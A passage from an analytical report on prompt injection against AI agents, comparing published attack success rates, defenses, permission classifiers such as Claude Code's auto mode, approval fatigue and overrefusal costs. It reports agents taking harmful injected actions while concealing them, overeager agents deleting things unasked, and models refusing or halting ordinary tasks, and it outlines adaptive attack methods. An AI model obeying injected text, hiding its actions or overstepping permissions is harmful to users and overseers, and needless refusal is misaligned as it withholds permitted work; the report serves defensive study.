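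Trust labels don't remove ambiguity, because someone still has to decide which sources to trust, and the software then treats that decision as certain. Costa and colleagues assume that the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The postmark-mcp server and the "random fact" tool both violated that assumption, because their descriptions became false or malicious after users had accepted them. A backdoored model would violate it too. In the poisoning experiments by Hu and colleagues, triggers worked best in the user's own request, and CaMeL shows that request to its planning model.

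The software may also enforce a sound policy badly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes labels a value as trusted even though untrusted data helped determine it. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified defense based on CaMeL, which set a policy from the user's request and screened the agent's commands against it. The defense did not measurably reduce attack success. That result applies only to the simplified version, but developers who borrow only CaMeL's main idea cannot assume they will get the full system's results.

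Companies also need to keep permissions up to date as they add tools and suppliers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for businesses that deploy agents, points out that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent is authorized to take. An agent might need a password for the payment system to look up old invoices but not be authorized to pay new ones.

### Influencing a permitted choice

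Hostile text may affect an agent's choice even when the agent can choose only from a fixed list. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested this with Jev, a model that receives a description of a situation and a list of actions, then outputs only its choice and a probability for each action. In each of 510 cases, Jev could complete the user's task, repeat the previous tool call or take the action the attacker wanted.

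The original attacks raised the average probability of the attacker's action by 4.3 percentage points, but Jev chose that action in only nine cases, or 1.8%. Adding an order to ignore all previous instructions weakened the attacks, and none succeeded. Wu and Lim then gave an automated attacker access to Jev's probabilities and let it try 24 variations of each attack. They counted an attack as successful if Jev chose the attacker's action in at least three of five new trials. Successes rose from nine cases to 18, or 3.5%.

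Most of the successes came from close decisions. In 13 cases, Jev's initial probability for the safe actions was at most 10 percentage points above its probability for the attacker's action, and the adaptive attack succeeded in all 13. When the gap was larger and the hostile text was only part of Jev's input, the attack succeeded in one of 468 cases. Wu and Lim looked for this pattern after the experiment, and 14 of the 18 successes involved the same attacker goal, a request to dispatch emergency services. They also tested only one version of one model, and their attacker chose from 72 variations of the text, so a more inventive attacker might do better.

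The attacker's action was always on Jev's list, so the study shows the limits of a list that still includes dangerous actions. In the invoice example, an agent limited to paying, verifying or declining could still lose 990 points if an attacker influenced its choice. If the designer also blocks unconfirmed payments, the worst an attacker can do with a genuine invoice is make the agent decline it instead of verifying it, which loses 8 points.

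## How often attacks on agents succeed

The benefit of blocking unconfirmed payments depends on how often attackers can take over the agent. Published success rates run from 0% to 100%, largely because researchers count different things. Some report the share of single attempts that work, while others give the attacker many tries at each scenario and report the share of scenarios in which at least one works. To estimate that benefit, a company would also need to know how often anyone tries to attack an agent like its own, which no laboratory test can measure.

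### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to break twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the defense and has plenty of computing power. For each defense, they used the automated attack they thought most likely to work. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

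The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses. Against three of them, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 1% or 2% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time. These three were Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust; Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text; and MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks.

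Attackers often succeeded without knowing how the defense worked, though knowing helped. The MELON defense runs a task a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. An automated attack beat it 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with that information. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

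The attacker revised each attack repeatedly, so 95% is roughly the share of scenarios in which a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, not the chance that a single malicious email works. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could fail and deliberately did not try to measure how much effort that takes. Effort seems to matter a great deal. The filter PIGuard let through 28% of the improved attacks in the AutoDojo study but 71% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, where the attacker could also see the filter's confidence score. The two studies used different agents, so effort may not explain the whole difference.

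### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest public test of the models themselves was a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with help from AI companies and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the participant write part of something the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

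Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. A model's developer was a better predictor of its resistance than its capability was, and the Claude and GPT models resisted more attacks than the rest.

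Real attackers would probably succeed less often than the participants, who could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message. But the rates count only attacks that the agent concealed, so they understate how often agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed it only about a quarter of the time, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts, four times its official rate. If the action is an irreversible bank transfer, the company loses the money even if the agent's reply reveals the attack.

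### Results for newer models

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. The 2026 figures vary more with the agent's setting than with the model's age. VentureBeat reported results from the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 and later from the card for Opus 4.8, a model released in May. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,810 attacks selected from the Arena and its April rerun.

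| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, no safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
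| GPT-5.6 Sol | Selected Arena attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected Arena attacks, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% |

The same model could be impossible to hijack in one setting and easy to hijack in another. An agent that works through a graphical interface reads whatever is on the screen, including advertisements and sidebars, which may give an attacker more opportunities than a coding task does. The Arena's results are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable when it used a graphical interface, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, but most models did worst when they called tools directly.

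A rate of 0% may not last. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the June card for Claude Fable 5, reports that an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario had success rates in coding of 0.41% against that model and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 came out after Opus 4.6, so either the newer model was weaker against such attacks or the attacker had improved.

Attack success rates are still generally falling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports a rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. GPT-6 Astra's rate within 15 attempts is 8.5%, less than a third of its predecessor's. The two companies' figures could be used to rank the models only if the attacks and safeguards were the same.

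But progress has not been steady. On a test of known attacks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3%, down from 99.8% for an earlier model. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The other 2.87% succeeded, compared with the 0.21% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-6 Astra a month earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI also saw jailbreak resistance decline in its November models and adjusted when they refuse risky requests. A company that switches to a newer or cheaper model therefore can't assume that attacks will succeed at the same rate as before.

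Attacks also succeed at different rates depending on whether reasoning is on, but the direction of the difference varies. With safeguards on, the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 fell from 0.5% to zero when the testers turned extended reasoning off. In contrast, 30% of the Arena's selected attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning on, and 35% succeeded with it off.

### Repeated attempts

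An attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, the formula gives 3.0% after 15 attempts, but Anthropic reported 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even a rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. A likelier explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Retries then achieve less on average, because the attacker wastes many of them on scenarios where nothing works. In symbols, if scenario $i$ has success rate $p_i$ and the average over $m$ scenarios is $\bar p$,

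$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^n.$$

For example, Anthropic's two figures would fit a model that resists every attack in about 97% of scenarios and has a 6% chance of failing on each attempt in the other 3%. The real pattern is probably less regular, but the example shows how much the clustering of successful attacks in a few scenarios matters for an attacker who keeps trying.

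| Attempts | Same 0.2% risk in every scenario | Risk confined to 3.3% of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| 200 | 33.0% | 3.3% |

Opus 4.6's results in the graphical interface also suggest clustering. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give a 79% chance of at least one success within eight attempts. The attacker needed 200 attempts to reach that rate and failed every time on about a fifth of the test cases.

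In the Arena, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or 324 per scenario on average. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios should have had no successful attacks, but 24 had none. Participants could choose their scenarios, so some of those 24 may have had fewer attempts. Across all scenarios, successes grew roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

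When successful attacks cluster on certain tasks, a company whose agent does only tasks that resist attack faces less risk than average, while one whose agent does a vulnerable task every day faces more. A company can't tell from the average which position it is in. But a single successful attack is strong evidence that the task is vulnerable. In the example above, it would raise the estimated chance that the next attempt on the same task succeeds from 0.2% to about 6%.

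### Attacks outside the known set

An uncertainty set built from known attacks may leave out the ones that matter. Nasr and colleagues argue that real attacks will differ from those in any fixed collection, because an attacker can always write something new. They add that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the Arena on every model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks on weak models are easier to collect, but testing a strong model only on those attacks may reveal very little about its vulnerability.

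OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra raise a similar concern. In the company's own tests, the share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. If those attempts were independent, the rate per attempt fell from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of about 3.5. OpenAI had trained Astra against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which also produced the company's tests, so the model may have improved most against the kind of attacker it trained with. Gray Swan's attacks were also harder to begin with, since each had already beaten at least one model.

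Some kinds of attack succeed much more often than others against the same model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that language models use to prepare compliance paperwork. Against Claude Sonnet 5, four types of attack succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time, but the average over all types was 10.7%, so at least one other type must have succeeded far more often. Against GPT-4o, 30% of attacks that tried to override its instructions succeeded, as did every attack that tried to falsify the content. An agent that has learned to ignore injected instructions may still believe false information, which is enough for a forged invoice to work.

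Adding the newest attacks to the set helps only until someone finds another. With only small changes, one attack template in the Arena worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Before anyone discovered it, a set based on past attacks would have implied that failures in those scenarios were nearly unrelated. The worst case for a company that runs many agents is a new template that works on most of them in the same week.

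### How often agents face attacks

All of these rates assume that someone is attacking. If a fraction $f$ of the items an agent reads contain an attack, and each attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a compromise per item is $fp$. Researchers have measured $p$ much more carefully than $f$.

The most useful figure for real traffic is probably from Check Point Research, whose detections of prompt injection rose to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed by May 2026. This is a rough guide, because the count includes false alarms and misses attacks the detector didn't recognize. The rise may also partly reflect better detection, and a security company's customers may not receive the same material as everyone else.

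If an agent reads 1,000 outside items a day, the expected number of successful attacks per year depends as much on $f$ as on $p$. That volume is plausible, since Dziemian (2026) notes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that deployed agents may process thousands.

| Share of items with an attack | Success rate 0.2% | Success rate 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3 a year | 310 a year |
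| 0.1% | 0.7 a year | 31 a year |
| 0.01% | One in 14 years | 3 a year |

The first row is probably too pessimistic. Laboratory attacks come from skilled people or powerful software with a clear view of the target, whereas much of the hostile text on the web isn't aimed at any particular agent. Gray Swan warns that even 0.5% is dangerous at this scale, but it also sells products to test and protect agents. Still, an average over all traffic is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that can move a large company's money. An attacker will study that agent, try many times, and choose the tasks where it is weakest, so both $f$ and $p$ may be far above average for the agents whose failures would do the most damage.

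### Consequences for the four positions

The 20-step browsing task shows why worst-case planners and expected utility maximizers need different measurements. The agent accepted the task only if the risk of compromise was below about 0.24% per page. With safeguards, an attack on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeds 0.5% of the time. A worst-case planner assumes every page carries an attack, so it refuses. An expected utility maximizer that thinks 1% of pages carry one puts the risk at 0.005% per page and values the task at about 9.8 points out of 10. Without safeguards, the maximizer's estimate of the risk rises to about 0.3% per page, and both refuse.

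The evidence favors maximizing expected utility when attacks are mostly crude and the agent's setting resembles the tests, but worst-case planning when attackers have a reason to adapt. A success rate that rises from 1% to 95% when attackers adapt is a poor basis for a forecast. A good model of the attacker could account for adaptation, but it would have to include attacks that nobody has seen yet.

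A rule between the two has the same problem. A designer using smooth ambiguity might give 95% weight to a model in which attacks succeed 0.2% of the time and 5% to one in which the attacker has found a method that works 95% of the time. The average success rate is 4.9%, nearly all of it from the second model. The tests provide some evidence for both success rates but none for the 5% weight.

The invoice example shows why permissions matter. Suppose 1% of invoices with new bank details are forged, and the agent's rule is to verify every such invoice by phone. The rule averages 7.9 points per invoice if the agent always follows it. If hidden text in a forged invoice takes over the agent with probability $h$ and makes it pay, the average falls by $0.01 \times 988h$, or $9.88h$.

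| Chance of takeover | Similar to | Average score without a block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Claude Opus 5, one attempt | 7.88 |
| 8.5% | GPT-6 Astra, within 15 attempts | 7.06 |
| 57.1% | Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface with safeguards, within 200 | 2.26 |
| 95% | Adaptive attack on Spotlighting | −1.49 |

If software blocks unconfirmed payments, the average is at least 7.9 in every row. The block adds more than 9 points in the last row but only 0.02 in the first, so a designer who trusts the lowest published rates could reasonably do without it for small payments.

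That trust is harder to justify for large ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can fail to break a defense but can never prove it robust. None of the twelve defenses they tested limited what the agent was allowed to do, so their results are evidence against relying on prompts, training and filters alone, but not against systems such as CaMeL. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. Designers who rely on a low success rate need to measure it again whenever the model or the attackers change. If they rely on a block instead, they need to check it again whenever the agent gains a new way to pay.

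## What overcaution costs

Attack success rates don't measure how much harmless work a cautious agent blocks, so designers have to measure that separately. Some of the most detailed figures come from coding agents, where each command is allowed or blocked separately and people can check afterward whether the decision was right.

### Auto mode's two-stage classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve commands and file changes. In auto mode, another AI model makes these decisions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August 2026, and by November interactive sessions started in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

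1. Software allows actions that change nothing, such as searching files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo.
2. Every other action goes to a classifier. Its first stage gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage looks at the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding.
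4. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so text hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. A separate filter scans those pages and files and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

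Anthropic measured the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions blocked, on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured the false negative rate, the share of dangerous actions let through, on two other sets. One contained 52 real overeager actions by the agent, such as deleting something without being asked. The other contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

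| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only what the first flags, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. In a task with 100 harmless actions that need checking, the first stage alone would block eight or nine, while the full pipeline would usually block none.

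### How many wrongful blocks a missed danger is worth

Whether the second stage is an improvement depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. Let $d$ be the share of actions that are dangerous, and let $M$ be the cost of missing one, measured in wrongful blocks. The average cost per action is

$$(1-d)\cdot \text{FPR} + d\,M\cdot \text{FNR},$$

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Adding the second stage saves $0.085-0.004=0.081$ wrongful blocks per harmless action and adds $0.17-0.066=0.104$ misses per dangerous one. The full pipeline is therefore better when

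$$M < \frac{1-d}{d}\cdot\frac{0.081}{0.104}.$$

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the full pipeline is better only when missing a dangerous action is less than about 778 times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe one. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit is about 7,788 times. The same method can compare the classifier with no checks and with blocking everything.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Allow everything if $M$ is | Use both stages if $M$ is | Use the first stage alone if $M$ is | Block everything if $M$ is |
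|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 77 | 77 to 1,370 | above 1,370 |
| 1 in 1,000 | below 5 | 5 to 778 | 778 to 13,850 | above 13,850 |
| 1 in 10,000 | below 48 | 48 to 7,788 | 7,788 to 138,600 | above 138,600 |

In the invoice example, a needless phone call loses 2 points and paying a forged invoice instead of calling loses 988, so $M$ is 988/2 = 494. If the company used a filter with the same error rates to choose which invoices needed a call, it should use both stages when one invoice in 1,000 is forged, but only the first when one in 100 is forged.

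A maxmin planner with no information about $d$ would be much more cautious. If it had to pick one of the four settings, it would block everything once a missed danger was more than about 15 times as bad as a wrongful block. Minimax regret gives the same answer here, because the loss under the best setting is zero both when every action is harmless and when every action is dangerous.

The limit of 778 is a rough figure because it depends on a small count. The second stage let through about five overeager actions that the first had flagged. If it had let through two, the limit would be about 2,100, and if it had let through ten, about 420. Using the error rates for data theft instead, the limit is about 2,075.

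The harm from a wrongful block also varies. Anthropic writes that the agent usually has to retry only once. If that takes a minute, 778 wrongful blocks amount to 13 hours of work. Many companies would lose more than that if they lost a production database, but an overwritten scratch file is worth far less. This suggests using different settings for different actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, similarly proposes letting low-risk actions go ahead automatically and requiring approval for risky ones. It also recommends ways to undo mistakes, which would lower $M$.

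Error rates also depend on the work the agent does. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, partly because more than a third of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The researchers chose unusually ambiguous tasks, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's, but they show that a classifier can be too lenient and too strict on the same set of tasks.

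### Approval fatigue

Asking the user instead of relying on a classifier may be less cautious than it seems, because people who have to approve one request after another tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, and that people make routine decisions mostly by quick, automatic thinking.

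Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six cases the tester rejected a command that auto mode allowed. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

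The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. They also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. Still, real users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may pay more attention when asked to approve a whole plan than when asked about one command after another.

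Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

Too many permission requests can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

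A guard that sends fewer actions for review may therefore stop more dangerous ones. Suppose one guard sends a person only the ten most suspicious actions in a session, including 70% of the dangerous ones. If the person rejects 17% of the dangerous actions they see, as the testers did early on, the guard stops about 12% of all dangerous actions. A second guard sends all 200 actions. If the person rejects 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 and 5% among the rest, the second guard stops only 8%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modeled reviewers who tire and similarly found that the safest policy sent fewer actions for review than it could have. Both calculations depend on how quickly people lose attention, which probably varies a lot between tasks.

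### Auto mode under attack

The 52 overeager actions involved no attacker, so they are a poor guide to prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test that separately, using 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a comparable automatic review.

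The result is limited evidence about auto mode. Without auto mode or any permission checks, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to stop. The attackers had also optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against auto mode. Even if the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

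A two-week exercise with the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier harder. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% on a set containing those attacks and others Anthropic had never seen.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests except the one by Ji and colleagues, and it published the results about its own product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement of the same name, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wants independent confirmation of the injection results. He describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The agent follows a software package's instructions to download some files before running the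 package's tests, but the download tool is malicious. Blocking every such download would prevent the attack but also a great deal of ordinary programming.

### False alarms from injection detectors

Many agents use a small classifier to look for injected instructions in everything a tool returns. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 such detectors on harmless tool outputs. To be sure the outputs were harmless, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task without any attacker or language model. The detectors' false positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%.

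Blocking one output can stop a whole task, so a detector with a moderate false positive rate can interrupt most tasks. The AgentDojo tasks in Liu's test had about 3.5 outputs each. If a detector blocks 30% of harmless outputs independently, the chance that it interrupts a task is $1-0.7^{3.5}$, or about 71%. ProtectAI v2 blocked 30.1% of outputs and would have interrupted 69.1% of tasks, while PIGuard would have interrupted 59.8%. In one banking task, PIGuard classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with certainty.

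| Detector | Harmless outputs blocked | Tasks interrupted | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

The first two columns of figures use each detector's default setting. Making PIGuard less sensitive solves its false alarm problem, but it then detects almost none of these attacks. Horizon-Labs does much better on both measures, probably because its developers trained it on the kind of material agents read. A company that uses PIGuard could therefore reduce both kinds of error by switching to Horizon-Labs. But Liu tested only fixed attacks, and attackers who adapted to Horizon-Labs would presumably get more attacks past it.

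Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside items a day and one contains an attack. A detector that catches 82% of attacks and has a 1% false positive rate would average about ten false alarms and fewer than one correct alarm a day. A reviewer would soon learn that nearly every alarm is false, which is likely to cause approval fatigue again.

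Harmless text about security is especially hard to classify. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that a detector with a near-perfect score on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of harmless prompts about security. None of the detectors they trained could keep that rate to 10% or less and still score well on ordinary data, whatever threshold they chose. Shire and Kim selected these prompts to be difficult, so a typical company would see fewer false alarms, though a security company might not.

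The guard in *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions at its default setting and 18 at maximum security. The guard was using a detector trained on injected text to judge actions such as writing a file or sending an email, and 14 of the 18 errors came from that detector.

### Overrefusal

Even without a separate filter, models can also refuse harmless requests, which is called overrefusal. In preliminary tests for the research benchmark *1GC-7RC* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the agent's own files for untrusted code and refused to edit them, which halted the task. The researchers had to add a note to every agent's instructions explaining that the files were its own.

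Earlier refusals can make an agent more likely to refuse ordinary tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven open models on such tasks after showing them examples of earlier refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the tasks with no examples, 5.4% after three examples, and 14.8% after 20. Gemma4-4B started at 15.7% and rose to 20.8%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B never exceeded 1%. An agent that correctly refuses several malicious requests may therefore become less useful for the rest of the session.

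Newer models differ in how well they refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but Anthropic found that it handled harmful ones slightly worse than other recent models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 handled both kinds of request well and had one of the lowest overrefusal rates of any recent Claude model.

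A model's own refusal rate may still understate what users experience. Anthropic found very low overrefusal in Claude Fable 5 in the areas its usage policy covers, but the safeguards around the model can pass a request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one general index of AI ability, mostly science questions. Another tester found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions in its tests. These safeguards target dangerous requests from users rather than injected text, but someone with a legitimate biology question loses the stronger model's help either way.

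### Accuracy and robustness

Researchers working on image classifiers had already asked whether resistance to attack must reduce ordinary performance. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, gives an example in which it must. A classifier has to guess a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, from one strong clue and many weak ones (say, 10,000). The strong clue matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak clue is a random number with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1.

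Each weak clue is nearly useless alone, but their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can change every clue by up to 0.06, they can shift that mean to $-0.03y$, and a classifier that relies on the weak clues will be wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong clue is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse it. A classifier that uses only this clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attacker.

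Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have both advantages in this setting. If the strong clue is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p$ = 95%, a classifier that is right 99% of the time without an attacker is right at most 19% of the time with one. An invoice agent faces a similar problem if it relies on layout, tone and spelling, which are useful clues until a forger copies them. The forger can't easily change the result of a call to the number on file.

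In 2019, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, a training method that lets the developer choose how much accuracy to give up. It minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty for predictions that change when an attacker alters the input:

$$\min_f\; E\Big[\ell(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ measures how much the prediction changes, $\epsilon$ limits how much the input can be altered, and $\beta$ is the weight on robustness. On a standard set of small photographs, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from about 89% to 85% and raised accuracy under attack from about 49% to 57%.

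Language-model agents may not face the same trade-off. The image classifier loses accuracy because it has to give up clues that are useful when nobody attacks. An agent that summarizes a web page loses nothing by ignoring commands hidden in it. The trade-off does arise when the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds, such as those on a to-do list. On these tasks, restrictive designs like CaMeL lose much of their usefulness even when there is no attack.

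### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, an automated attacker, offers some evidence that training can make a language model more robust without making it refuse more. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes training it by self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models improve by competing. The defender works on an ordinary task, such as researching a question on the web, and the attacker may alter one thing the defender reads. The attacker tests and revises its text before submitting a final version, and earns a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so a defender that refused everything would score badly.

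OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One kind of attack imitates the model's reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. On whole classes of attacks and tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks.

OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), acknowledges that a model can look safer simply by doing less. OpenAI tested for this and found that normal capabilities were unaffected, but the announcement gives no figures. GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in many other ways, so even a higher score on ordinary tasks would not show that the robustness training did not reduce performance. The cleanest test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

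The gains may also be narrower than OpenAI's own tests suggest. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model ran without automatic review. OpenAI's models were more vulnerable when they operated a browser through screenshots, which fits with what Wallace and colleagues admit, that GPT-Red had less training with images than with text.

### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

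If language models are already ambiguity-averse, a designer might hope they will be suspicious of strangers' email without further training. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave several small open models a version of Ellsberg's choice between two urns. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in unknown proportion. The model won money if it drew red. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger tendency than people usually show. One version of Olmo3-7B seemed neutral, but its choices mostly depended on the order in which the options appeared.

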